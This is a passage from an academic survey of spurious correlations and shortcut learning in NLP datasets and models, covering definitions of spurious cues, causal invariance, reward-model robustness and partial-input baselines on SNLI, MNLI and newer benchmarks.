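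Ravuru and Srivastava support the exemption with an experiment. They had a language model rewrite texts to remove a suspicious pattern while keeping the correct label, then checked whether a BERT classifier became less confident in the label associated with the pattern. Its confidence fell for 9 of 10 patterns in natural language inference, but for none of the 13 they could test in two collections of film reviews. However, a rewrite that keeps a review favourable will often replace one word of praise with another, which the classifier can use instead. The result suggests that the classifier did not depend on any particular word, but it does not show that words of praise are legitimate cues.

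Ravuru and Srivastava also used their method to search RewardBench2, a collection of prompts with better and worse answers that researchers use to test systems for scoring chatbots. In its safety section, an apologetic refusal predicted the better answer with 100% precision. They list this among the biases they found. But refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request, so part of this correlation is probably what the safety questions are meant to measure, though it is harder to justify treating the apology as a sign of a better answer.

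Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023), in *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization*, add a middle category between valid and spurious patterns. They call the link between "good" and a positive review a reasonable heuristic because it usually works but fails with negation or sarcasm. They reserve "spurious" for patterns with little or no basis in language. Their main example is a model that searches medical abstracts for statements that one protein modifies another. A simple decision tree could largely reproduce the model's answers from features such as how often the proteins' names appeared and how close together they were. On the test set, 62.5% of the relationships the model predicted were real. When experts checked 30 of its confident predictions from other abstracts, only 6 were right. Reliance on the distance between names may explain the drop, but real cases may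 also have been rarer in those abstracts, which would lower the figure for any model.

### The case against removing every correlation

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) sorts the definitions used in language research into three groups: "ingenuine", "ungeneralizable" and "every-word".

A correlation is not genuine if it exists for no apparent reason, like the one in SNLI between "cat" and contradiction. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) uses a similar standard, calling a correlation genuine if one would expect the word to help determine the label, all else being equal. The name "Spielberg" does not meet this standard. It predicts a positive review because many of Steven Spielberg's films get good reviews, but the name is not praise, and it would mislead a classifier if he made a bad film. Two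 people applied the standard to words that a classifier relied on heavily, and they generally agreed, 96% of the time in one case. The human-competence criterion calls for a similar judgment, but theirs was easier because they only had to know what words like "wonderful" mean.

Schwartz and Stanovsky find this kind of definition appealing but subjective. People may disagree about whether "not" has a genuine connection with contradiction, and even a genuine cue like "amazing" misleads a model in some contexts. Another definition counts a correlation as spurious if it is ungeneralizable, meaning that it works for certain examples but not in general. Under this definition, it doesn't matter whether the cue seems genuine, but someone must decide how badly it has to fail. Gardner and colleagues' every-word definition removes that decision too by counting all single-word correlations as spurious.

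Dataset builders often try to remove spurious correlations by balancing, which means adding or discarding examples until a cue no longer predicts the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing single words is not enough. They imagine a training set of four short reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still label all four reviews correctly by memorising the phrases. It may then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". If context can change the meaning of a word, it can also change the meaning of a pair of words, so the argument for balancing words also applies to pairs. Gardner and colleagues admit that their choice of what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary.

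Serrano and colleagues found this problem in real data. They gave some SNLI examples more weight in training and others less, to balance 3,866 words at once. The average gap between a word's share of each label and an even split fell from 5.7 to 4.0 percentage points, but in a sample of 200 word pairs, the corresponding gap rose from 5.9 to 12.2 points. Models trained on the reweighted examples still did better when a word appeared with its usual label than with an unusual one, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker than before. The models may have learned the words' old associations through the pairs. Serrano and colleagues also suggest that the unusual examples were too few and too alike for the models to learn from, even with more weight.

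If pairs were balanced as well, the set of tiny reviews would have nothing left to learn, because "very good" and the other three phrases would each be negative half the time. Schwartz and Stanovsky make this point with the logical function XOR, which means "one or the other but not both". Neither input alone gives any information about the output, but the two together determine it. If a builder balances every combination of words up to the length of the longest text, no model can learn anything from the dataset. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether there is a good stopping point in between. XOR satisfies the every-word condition and is still learnable, so the example does not refute Gardner and colleagues, but they need a separate reason for stopping at single words.

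Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that a good stopping point is worth finding. Writers leave most of the context unsaid, and readers fill it in with what is usually true. For example, people are generally happy to receive a gift, and an elephant is generally taller than a zebra. These generalizations have exceptions, but a reader who did not know the generalizations would struggle with ordinary texts. If a dataset builder made gifts disappoint people as often as they pleased them, a model would have no default assumption to apply when a story mentions a gift and nothing else.

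Such defaults can mislead, as Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge. They gave a RoBERTa model a review whose writer was greatly surprised because the film "turned out different" than expected. A reader cannot tell whether the surprise was pleasant, but the model classified the review as positive with 99.99% confidence. They propose letting models decline to answer or ask for more information, and training them on more examples of negation, sarcasm and metaphor. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they think dataset builders have good reason to remove.

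Much of this disagreement disappears if researchers use different kinds of data for training and testing. Gardner and colleagues want above all to measure understanding, whereas Schwartz and Stanovsky object mainly to balanced training sets. A model could learn from ordinary text that gifts usually please people, and then take a test in which half of them disappoint. The test would be fair as long as each item gave a careful reader enough context to tell which. The two sides would still disagree about how to train the model. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows that ordinary language almost never satisfies the every-word condition. Builders therefore need knowledge of the subject to decide which of the many violations matter.

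### One cue under each definition

In SNLI, the word "favorite" strongly predicts the label "neutral". Few people reading the examples would notice this, but Serrano and colleagues explain it. A photograph of a man eating a sandwich does not show whether it is his favorite, and neither does a description of the photograph. The hypothesis "The man is eating his favorite sandwich" therefore neither follows from the premise nor conflicts with it. The pattern should hold in any dataset whose premises describe only what a photograph can show.

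| Definition | Is the correlation spurious? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | Not for descriptions of photographs, but probably for interviews | People in interviews say what they like |
| Relevance | Debatable | The word signals a claim that a photograph cannot support, but the task is to compare two sentences |
| Harmfulness | No | Relying on it harms nobody in any obvious way |
| Human-likeness | Yes | A person would compare the hypothesis with the premise |
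| Causal | No | Adding the word can change the right answer from "entailment" to "neutral" |
| Ingenuine | No | The correlation has a good explanation |
| Every-word | Yes | The word appears with "neutral" far more than a third of the time |

Under the human-competence criterion, the verdict would depend on whether the model also uses the premise, as with "asleep". A model that ignored the premise would still answer "neutral" even if the premise included the fact that the sandwich was the man's favourite.

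## Can causal analysis decide which cues are valid?

"Favorite" is a legitimate cue by the causal standard because adding the word can change the right answer. This standard is appealing because it depends on how the world works rather than on anyone's opinion. But it also excludes some cues that work well.

One such cue is the brightness of the night, which alone can be used to predict the size of the tides. The difference between high and low water is greatest around the full and new moons and smallest around the half moons. The moon's phase also determines how bright a clear night is, so very bright and very dark nights go with large tides and half-lit nights with small ones. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* uses this example and applies the term "correlation" to any such relationship, linear or not.

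Whether a correlation is causal depends on what would happen under an intervention, which sets one variable from outside and leaves the rest of the system alone. Large tides are common on bright nights, but floodlights along the coast would brighten the night without moving the sea, and a barrier across the bay would flatten the tide without darkening the night. Neither variable affects the other. The moon's phase affects both, which makes it a confounder. In the usual notation, P(large tide | bright night) is the probability of a large tide on nights that happen to be bright, and P(large tide | do(bright night)) is the probability on nights that somebody has made bright. The first is high, while the second is the ordinary rate of large tides.

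A non-causal correlation can be reliable, though researchers often treat "non-causal" as if it meant "unreliable". *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three current definitions of a shortcut. One covers any feature whose correlation with the label is non-causal and therefore unreliable once the process that generates the data changes. Moonlight doesn't cause tides, but the link between them is reliable because the moon's orbit is unlikely to change soon. A new street lamp beside a light meter, however, would break the correlation between the meter's readings and the tides. Causal analysis can identify the changes that would break a correlation, but someone still has to judge whether those changes are likely.

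There is some reason to expect non-causal correlations to be more fragile in general. Eisenstein cites the idea that a change of setting usually alters only a few parts of a complex system. In language, how often people say a given thing varies a lot between sources, while the meanings of words are fairly stable. A correlation that depends on frequencies is therefore more likely to fail in a new setting than one that depends on meanings.

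### A small grammar for restaurant comments

Eisenstein uses a small artificial language to work out where correlations come from. In the language's simplest form, every sentence has a food ("the pizza" or "the sushi"), a verb ("was" or "wasn't") and an adjective ("delicious" or "disappointing"). The label marks whether the comment is positive, and depends only on the verb and the adjective. "The pizza wasn't disappointing" is labeled positive, and would still be if it were about sushi.

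The grammar first picks a food and a verdict together. A number α, between −1 and 1, sets how strongly they are linked.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Pizza** | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| **Sushi** | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

Half of all comments are about pizza, and a fraction (1 + α)/2 of these are positive, or 80% if α is 0.6. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive label, although replacing the word never changes the label. A model that relied on the word would do badly on comments from diners who prefer sushi.

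The grammar then puts the verdict into words. A positive verdict becomes "was delicious" with probability β₊ and "wasn't disappointing" otherwise. A negative verdict becomes "was disappointing" with probability β₋ and "wasn't delicious" otherwise. If β₊ is 0.9 and β₋ is 0.7, then out of 100 positive and 100 negative comments, "wasn't" appears in 10 positive and 30 negative ones, so 75% of the comments containing it are negative. "Delicious" appears in 90 positive and 30 negative ones, so 75% of the comments containing it are positive.

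If both probabilities are one half, the four phrasings are equally common, and each word appears equally often with either label. No single word then predicts the label, but replacing "wasn't" with "was", or "delicious" with "disappointing", still reverses it every time. A word can therefore affect the label without being correlated with it.

"Wasn't" is uninformative only if β₊ = β₋, and "delicious" is uninformative only if β₊ = 1 − β₋. For this tiny language to be a competency problem, α must be exactly zero and β₊ and β₋ must both be one half. A larger grammar would add more conditions.

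Eisenstein concludes that dataset builders should concentrate on words that correlate with the label but could be changed without changing it. Correlations alone cannot identify these words, because "pizza" and "delicious" may correlate equally with the label. Someone who understands reviews has to add that the food's name does not determine the verdict. Even this knowledge does not settle every case. Many researchers object when a model treats negation as a sign of contradiction, but few would object if it treated "delicious" as a sign of praise. In the grammar, "wasn't" and "delicious" both correlate with the label and affect it, so objecting only to "wasn't" requires a further reason.

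### Words that matter without settling the answer

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe the difference between a word like "pizza" and a word like "not" with two probabilities:

- Probability of necessity: among examples that contain the word and have a given label, the probability that the label would change if another suitable word took its place.
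- Probability of sufficiency: among examples that lack the word and have some other label, the probability that putting the word in would produce the given label.

The hypothesis "The man is not cooking" contradicts the premise "A man is frying eggs in a small kitchen". Replacing "not" with "now" turns the contradiction into an entailment, so "not" was necessary here. But "not" is often insufficient to produce a contradiction. For example, "The man lives alone" and "The man does not live alone" are both neutral given the same premise. In the review "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", the director's name has a low probability of being necessary for the positive label and a low probability of being sufficient for it. Another name would leave the review positive, and adding Spielberg's name to a hostile review would not make it favourable.

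Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a word as one minus its probability of sufficiency. Both "Spielberg" and "not" are spurious by this definition. A good model should ignore the director's name, but it should use "not", as even a perfect reader must, without relying on that word alone.

The formula understates the spuriousness of words that simply reverse the label. In Eisenstein's grammar, changing "was" to "wasn't" in a positive comment always makes it negative, so "wasn't" has a probability of sufficiency of 1 for the negative label and a spuriousness of zero. But the same change also makes negative comments positive. The formula excludes this second case because it uses only examples that start with the other label.

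Most of the experiments by Joshi and colleagues concern word overlap, the share of a hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise. High overlap often accompanies entailment, but "The doctor paid the actor" does not follow from "The actor paid the doctor". They trained RoBERTa-large on MNLI, a dataset like SNLI with a wider range of texts, and tested it on high-overlap pairs that were not entailments. It got 93.6% right when the pairs came from MNLI, but only 56.2% when they came from HANS, a test set designed to expose models that rely on overlap. HANS also contains many constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as certain passive sentences, so the low score may partly reflect unfamiliar grammar.

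They also tried removing the correlation by balancing the labels. They compared overlap with an irrelevant cue they had planted, two exclamation marks at the end of the hypothesis. Models trained only on examples with the exclamation marks did about as well on examples without them, and vice versa. Models trained on balanced high-overlap examples did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, because the two kinds of example required different skills. Matching "the whole week" with "the entire week" takes knowledge of words, while inferring that northern Canada is cold takes knowledge of the world. Balancing can stop a cue from predicting the label, but it does not teach a model how the cue combines with the rest of the input.

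Deleting the cue can make the model less accurate. Joshi and colleagues repeatedly removed from the model's internal numbers whatever a simple classifier could use to detect overlap. Once most of that information was gone, accuracy fell sharply on the high-overlap pairs that were not entailments. Removing the information about exclamation marks did little harm.

To estimate the two probabilities, a person has to label the edited examples. This is fairly easy for language, and it differs from what the human-competence criterion requires, because the labeler only has to answer the edited question and doesn't need an opinion about the cue. Someone who would never have thought "favorite" relevant can still say whether the man in the photograph is eating a sandwich.

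But editing misclassifies some valid cues, such as the imagined comma before a pronoun that refers to somebody named much earlier. Deleting the comma would not change whom the pronoun refers to, so both probabilities would be close to zero, and the comma would count as irrelevant. The comma is still evidence of what the writer meant because it is an effect of that meaning, just as a fever is evidence of an infection even though lowering the fever does not cure the infection.

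### When the answer comes before the text

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, show that the direction of causation affects what one should require of a model. They start with a factor Z that an analyst thinks should not influence the prediction, such as the genre of a film. A model *f* is counterfactually invariant to Z if its prediction would have been the same whatever value Z had taken:

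*f*(X(*z*)) = *f*(X(*z′*)) for all values *z* and *z′*

X(*z*) is the text as it would have been if Z had been *z*. Nobody can observe the same critic's review of the same film in two genres, so Veitch and colleagues worked out what invariance implies for ordinary data.

In some tasks, the text causes the label. For example, shoppers read a product review and then vote on whether it was helpful. Suppose that people who buy books write warmer reviews than other shoppers and also vote more generously. Warm reviews will then get more votes, even if their warmth helps nobody. When this kind of confounding creates the link between warmth and votes, an invariant model must give warm and cold reviews the same overall distribution of predictions.

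In other tasks, the label causes the text. For example, a viewer gives a film a star rating, then writes a review to explain it. Here an invariant model has to treat comedies and horror films alike only when they have the same rating. Suppose the two genres are equally common, and 70% of comedies and 40% of horror films get good ratings. A perfect model would reproduce these percentages. A model forced to predict good ratings equally often for both genres would be wrong about at least 15% of the films. The same-rating requirement can also apply when the text causes the label, if the link between the cue and the label arose from how the examples were selected.

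Veitch and colleagues tested this by training BERT on Amazon reviews with a penalty for violating one requirement or the other. They swapped positive adjectives for negative ones in tasks where tone should not have mattered. The penalty that matched the direction of causation made the predictions less sensitive to the swap. In the product-category task, where the label came before the text, the mismatched penalty made them more sensitive. The matching penalties also helped when the researchers changed how often tone and label went together. Without a penalty, the model that predicted helpfulness did worse than chance once the link between tone and label reversed strongly enough.

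It is not always clear whether the label causes the text or the reverse. In many inference datasets, writers received a label and composed a sentence to fit it, so the label came first. But as Eisenstein notes, one can also say that an annotator has to read the text to arrive at the label.

Even with the right direction, meeting the requirement does not prove that a model is invariant. Fawkes and Evans (2023) show why in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, using a two-variable example. Suppose a model calls half of all warm reviews helpful and half of all cold ones. It might give each review the same verdict if the tone were different, or it might reverse every verdict. The totals would be the same in both cases. Fawkes and Evans proved that no set of such statistical requirements limits how often the predictions would change. Veitch and colleagues' penalties did work fairly well in practice,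 but the researchers could confirm this only by editing the reviews.

The analyst also has to choose Z, because causal analysis does not determine it. An enthusiastic customer may write a longer, more detailed review, which really is more helpful. A model that is invariant to enthusiasm must then ignore a useful cue, even if the cue works everywhere. Veitch and colleagues leave it to the analyst to decide whether such a link is spurious.

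Later work on chatbots also depends on human choices. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second model that scores answers according to what people seem to prefer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, used a penalty like Veitch and colleagues' to make these scores less sensitive to factors such as length and flattery, but they had to name each factor in advance. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports a reward model whose average score hardly varies with the length of the answer. The method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) can work without a list of bad cues, but it still needs a list of the qualities that ought to count. It pairs two answers with a question that neither of them addresses and trains the model to score them equally, so that bullet points, for example, do not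 raise the score by themselves.

### When two cues always agree

Sometimes test results cannot show which of two cues a model is using. Oh and Jin (2026) give an example from chest X-rays in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. Suppose that in every hospital, sick patients are X-rayed in one position and healthy patients in another. A model that detects the disease and a model that detects only the position would then get the same test results.

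The two models make the same prediction for every patient, so testing them against the true diagnoses gives identical results, and no calculation based on those results can distinguish the models. Adding another hospital helps only if disease and position do not always occur together there. Otherwise, the results remain identical, however many patients the hospital contributes.

A single sick patient in the position of a healthy one could settle the matter. By assumption, no such patient will turn up unless someone arranges it. Oh and Jin describe two ways to do this. Researchers could edit an image to add signs of disease while keeping the position fixed, or they could find a ward where staff photograph everyone in the same position. They would need to know what the disease looks like to do the first, and where position is not linked to disease to do the second. That knowledge has to come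 from outside the model and its test results.

An accurate explanation of the model does not remove this need. It might show that the model relies on position, but not whether position is part of the disease. Building the model so that it can use only the lungs would solve the problem in this case, but only because the builders already knew where to look.

The argument is strictly valid only if the two cues always agree, which is rare for real proxies. If a few sick patients are in the healthy position, researchers can check what the model predicts for them. But they first have to think of checking the position, which is difficult if nobody has noticed the cue.

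Evidence from more varied conditions can help where a larger number of similar cases cannot. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers a system that makes good decisions after a wide range of interventions on its surroundings, when it knows which intervention has taken place. The paper proves that, in almost all such tasks, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the surroundings from the system's decisions alone, and that better decisions allow a more accurate reconstruction. This does not contradict Oh and Jin, because the range of interventions has to be very wide and a collection of ordinary hospital records does not contain it.

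### A cue about which nobody knows anything

Oh and Jin's argument seems to leave little chance of validating a truly new cue. If nobody knows how to change the cue separately or where it might stop correlating with the answer, a model's success cannot show whether the cue is a discovery or a proxy.

The best reply is that the model's success does not have to show this. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) separates finding a hypothesis from justifying it, an old distinction in the philosophy of science. Scientists can use a network to find hypotheses even if nobody understands how it works, as long as they then test those hypotheses by other means.

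One of Duede's examples comes from knot theory, where mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometry was related to a number called its signature, which comes from algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, where chance would give 25%. Three of the measurements accounted for most of its success. The mathematicians used these to form a conjecture, found knots that violated it, revised it and proved the new version. The proof is valid whether or not the network was right by accident.

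Proof is not available in most sciences. Duede's other example is a network that forecast where aftershocks would follow an earthquake. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. The researchers then found three known physical quantities, mostly measures of stress in the rock, that explained nearly all the variation in its forecasts. Duede considers the revised theory justified because it fits basic physics and predicts better than the old one. The better predictions alone would be open to Oh and Jin's objection, so much of the justification has to come from the fit with physics.

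This kind of checking is easiest in fields that are already well understood. Rathkopf (2025), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, examines models that generate protein structures and weather forecasts. Their outputs sometimes include things that do not exist, and scientists use what they know about proteins or weather to filter or qualify the results. Rathkopf argues that scientists can build reliable procedures for doing this only where knowledge of the subject is fairly mature.

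But researchers can know how to test a cue even when they know nothing about the cue itself. They did not need to expect that ceftriaxone and lansoprazole would interact. Once the records suggested the interaction, they could check it because they already knew how to test on cells in the laboratory whether drugs block the potassium channel involved. Random assignment requires even less knowledge. If a lottery decides who receives a treatment, no hidden confounder can systematically produce the difference between the groups, so researchers do not need to know what the possible confounders are.

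Such an experiment can confirm that a cue has an effect, but a cue without one may still be useful. Shining floodlights on the sea would show that brightness does not move it, but brightness would still predict the tides wherever there were no floodlights. Defending a non-causal cue requires finding the common cause or showing that the link has held under many different conditions. Oh and Jin accept that a good record can justify predictions without any explanation, but they object to treating the record as evidence of how the phenomenon works. Sailors were right to predict tides from the moon long before Newton explained the connection, but they could not have used their records to predict what would happen after somebody built a barrier across the harbour.

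## Does solving a test item without reading all of it prove that the model cheated?

A researcher who suspects a particular cue can change it and see whether the model's answer changes, but this does not work for a cue that nobody has thought of. If a task requires two pieces of text, the researcher can instead hide one and test the model on the other. If the model still does well, the visible text probably contains a cue to the answer, even if nobody yet knows what it is.

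Researchers call a model tested in this way a partial-input baseline. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe four steps:

1. Choose which part of each item to keep.
2. Delete the rest from every training and test example.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Score it on the reduced test set.

The usual comparison is with the score for always giving the most common answer. The model in step 3 is new, so the result describes the dataset and is not direct evidence about a model that has always had the complete items.

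### Hypotheses without premises

Two groups applied this check to natural language inference by hiding the premises. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used a simple classifier based only on words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, while always choosing the most common label would give 34.3%. On MNLI, it scored about 53%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, reached 69.0% on SNLI with a neural network. Neither group tested people on the hypotheses alone, so it is unclear how well a person would do.

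The words that predict the labels show how the workers wrote the sentences. Poliak and colleagues found that 91% of the SNLI hypotheses containing "asleep" were labeled as contradictions, as were 95% of those containing "sleeps". The photographs mostly show people doing things, so the quickest way to write a contradiction was usually to say that the person was sleeping. "Cat" also predicts contradiction, probably because so many photographs show dogs. To write an entailment, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "guitar" with "instrument". For neutral hypotheses, they often added a purpose or a word like "tall" or "sad", which made these sentences longer on average.

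The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Gururangan and colleagues point out that the workers saw a sample premise about two dogs running through a field. The sample entailment mentioned "animals outdoors", and the sample neutral hypothesis said the puppies were running "to catch a stick". In the finished dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" were likewise associated with entailment, and purpose clauses with neutral.

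Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets, and on four of them their classifier did no better than always giving the most common answer. It did better on the other six, for reasons that varied. In one dataset, a program had made false hypotheses by swapping words, producing sentences like "That is the way the system creations". The classifier had apparently learned to detect bad grammar. Only 20% of 50 hypotheses that it correctly labelled as not entailed were grammatical, compared with 88% of 50 that it correctly labelled as entailed.

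Another dataset asked whether somebody or something in a sentence was aware, moved, changed and so on. The hypothesis-only classifier scored 86.6%, while the best published result for models that read everything was 80.6%. It correctly accepted that "experts" were sentient and rejected the same statement about "the campaign". It didn't need the premise for this, because experts are people and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues distinguish such knowledge of the world, which may be a legitimate part of understanding language, from statistical accidents of the dataset, but the score alone doesn't show which of the two the classifier used.

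### How much is a cue worth?

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) measured how much a model can gain from a giveaway word. Each item in their test has a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions, called warrants. The model must choose the warrant that connects the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google. The wrong one is that they all do, which would make the reason support the opposite claim. In the best of 20 training runs, BERT chose correctly 77% of the time. People without training in the task averaged 80%, and trained people 91%.

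Niven and Kao describe each cue with three quantities:

- applicability, α: the number of items in which the cue appears in one warrant but not the other;
- productivity, π: the share of those items in which the warrant with the cue is the right one;
- coverage, ξ: the applicability divided by the total number of items, α/*n*.

The strongest single cue was the word "not", with a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61% in the whole dataset. Out of 100 items, a model that picks the warrant with "not" whenever only one has it would apply this rule to 64 and get 39 right. If it guessed on the other 36, it would get 18 more right, for a total of 57%. Gardner and colleagues' z-test measures how surprising a word's association with a label would be if it were due to chance, while coverage and productivity measure how much a model could gain from using the word.

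In the test set, the productivity of "not" was only 52%, so the same rule would score less than 52% there. BERT must have combined it with other cues. Niven and Kao trained BERT on the warrants alone, and its best run reached 71%. Adding the reasons raised the best score by four points, and adding the claims instead raised it by two. They add these gains to the 71% and conclude that statistical cues account for all of BERT's 77%. This sum is weak evidence, because gains from separate runs need not add up. The median run also scored lower with reasons or claims added than with warrants alone.

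Their other test is more convincing. Negating a claim makes the other warrant the right one, so they added a copy of every item with the claim negated and the answer reversed. A model that ignores the claim will choose the same warrant both times and be right once, for a score of 50%. When they trained BERT on the original items and tested it on the balanced set, its best run scored 53% and its median run 50.5%. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. The result supports this for the models they trained, which had only 1,210 original training items, but it does not show what BERT could have learned from better data. The human scores cover only the original items.

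### A low score does not clear a dataset

If a partial-input baseline does no better than guessing, it is tempting to conclude that the dataset has no artifacts. Feng and colleagues show why this does not follow. They invented six code words, put one in each premise and one in each hypothesis, and let the pair determine the label:

| Premise has | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
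|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **C** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **E** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once. A model that sees only one code word therefore learns nothing about the label, while a model that sees both can always get it right. If the items contained only the code words, both partial-input baselines would score at chance, even though the dataset would consist entirely of an artifact.

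To look for something similar in real data, Feng and colleagues gave a BERT model each SNLI hypothesis and the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% with the hypothesis alone to 74.6%, compared with 88.3% for the complete input. The 4.5-point gain equals 15% of the hypothesis-only model's errors.

They call this an artifact because the extra noun seems useless to a person. In one example, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra noun is "camera". The hypothesis-only model wrongly answered "entailment", but with the noun, the model correctly answered "contradiction". Similar training examples described children smiling at cameras.

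The word "camera" may be useful. People usually smile for photographs, so a person who learned that the missing sentence ended in "camera" might well guess that the boy was not crying. In another example, the extra noun "train" is plainly relevant to the hypothesis that a boy is playing with toys, because the premise concerns a toy train. Feng and colleagues did not ask people to judge the nouns or to answer with them. Some of the gain may therefore come from sensible inference, though the code words are enough to make their logical point.

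The same point applies to building datasets. The SWAG benchmark uses wrong answers chosen to fool a group of partial-input models and other simple classifiers, but BERT solved it easily when given the complete items. Feng and colleagues suggest that such filtering may make a dataset just hard enough to defeat the models used as filters. BERT's success does not show that it used artifacts, since it may have been better at the task.

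### A high score does not convict a model

Gururangan and colleagues, by contrast, used a successful baseline to draw a conclusion about other models. They called an example "easy" if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right and "hard" if not. The best of three models given the complete input scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples but only 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts.

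The gap suggests that the model relies on these cues to some extent, but its 72.7% accuracy on the hard examples is evidence that it doesn't rely on them completely. The hypothesis-only classifier scored zero on those examples by definition, so a model that used exactly the same cues would also have scored zero. Some of the gap may exist because the hard examples are harder for everyone.

*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) compares a model to a person learning from examples that contain giveaways. Without the premises, the person has to use the giveaways, but with the complete examples they may still learn to do the task properly. Finding out what a model does with complete examples requires testing a model that has them.

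They selected SNLI test examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based classifier had answered correctly, then rewrote each premise to change the right label, leaving the hypothesis alone. In one example, the hypothesis says that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise had her walking the ox in a lush green field, so the label was "contradiction". In the new premise, the ox carries her through the middle of the Sahara, so the label is "entailment". A second person labelled the edited pairs without seeing the intended answers, and agreement was substantial.

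A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer before and after the edit. RoBERTa, which had trained on the complete examples, often gave the new answer:

| Label before the edit | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Entailment** | – | 76% | 76% |
| **Neutral** | 42% | – | 78% |
| **Contradiction** | 90% | 78% | – |

Srikanth and Rudinger also edited 300 examples of a related task, in which a model decides whether a new fact makes a statement more or less likely. For example, if a man is sitting in a dim restaurant, learning that he is browsing a menu makes it less likely that he is eating. The model got about 75% of the edited versions right.

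They describe these accuracies as consistently above 70%, but the 42% is an exception. That figure comes from only 50 examples, so it could be off by more than ten points, but the shortfall is too large to be chance. The model may still associate words like "favorite" with "neutral" even after the premise has confirmed the detail. So the model does use premises, but apparently not always enough to overcome a strong cue in the hypothesis.

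*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extends this kind of test to more tasks and datasets, and to models that learn from a few examples in the prompt. It finds that some models still rely on only part of the input when given all of it, depending on the task and the data. A partial-input baseline therefore shows that a shortcut is available, and a counterfactual test can show whether a particular model uses it.

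### Word patterns in newer benchmarks

SNLI dates from 2015, and its makers could not have known about these checks. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, looked for simple giveaways in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks for large language models, on subjects including law, moral judgment, causal reasoning and spatial reasoning. For each benchmark, they trained logistic regression, a basic statistical classifier, on features such as counts of words and neighbouring word pairs. The features come from the whole item, but the classifiers cannot follow an argument. Unlike the z-test, they can combine many weak cues.

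The benchmarks have different numbers of options, so accuracy alone would be hard to compare. Pacchiardi and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for guessing:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed accuracy and *P*ₑ is the accuracy expected by chance. With two equally common answers, 80% accuracy gives κ = (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6. With three, about 73% accuracy gives the same value. A κ of zero means the classifier does no better than chance.

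Kappa was above 0.2 in 9 of the 19 benchmarks, which the researchers treat as the minimum for real agreement. It was consistently above 0.6 in two of those nine, one on corporate lobbying and one on spatial inference. The researchers argue that kappa should be close to zero in a fully controlled benchmark. This standard is about as demanding as Gardner and colleagues' definition.

It is less clear whether language models use these patterns. Pacchiardi and colleagues compared the accuracy of 44 models on items that the simple classifiers got right and items that they got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on the items the classifiers got right, but none of these differences was statistically significant at the 5% level after a correction for testing 11 companies' models. They call the evidence inconclusive and note that those items may also be easier.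 Another reason for doubt is that the classifiers were trained on items from the same benchmark, while a language model would have to learn the pattern elsewhere, for example from leaked test items or similar questions in its training data.

### Choosing an answer without the question

Large language models can also take a partial-input test without new training. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models (Llama 2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and the much smaller Phi-2) only the answer options of multiple-choice questions. The prompt included 5 to 25 solved examples in the same form, depending on the benchmark. The benchmarks were ARC, which covers school science; MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects; and HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short text.

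In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the models clearly scored higher than they would have by always choosing the most common letter. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, for Llama 2 on HellaSwag, where it answered 58.5% of the questions correctly. Balepur and colleagues then tested three possible explanations.

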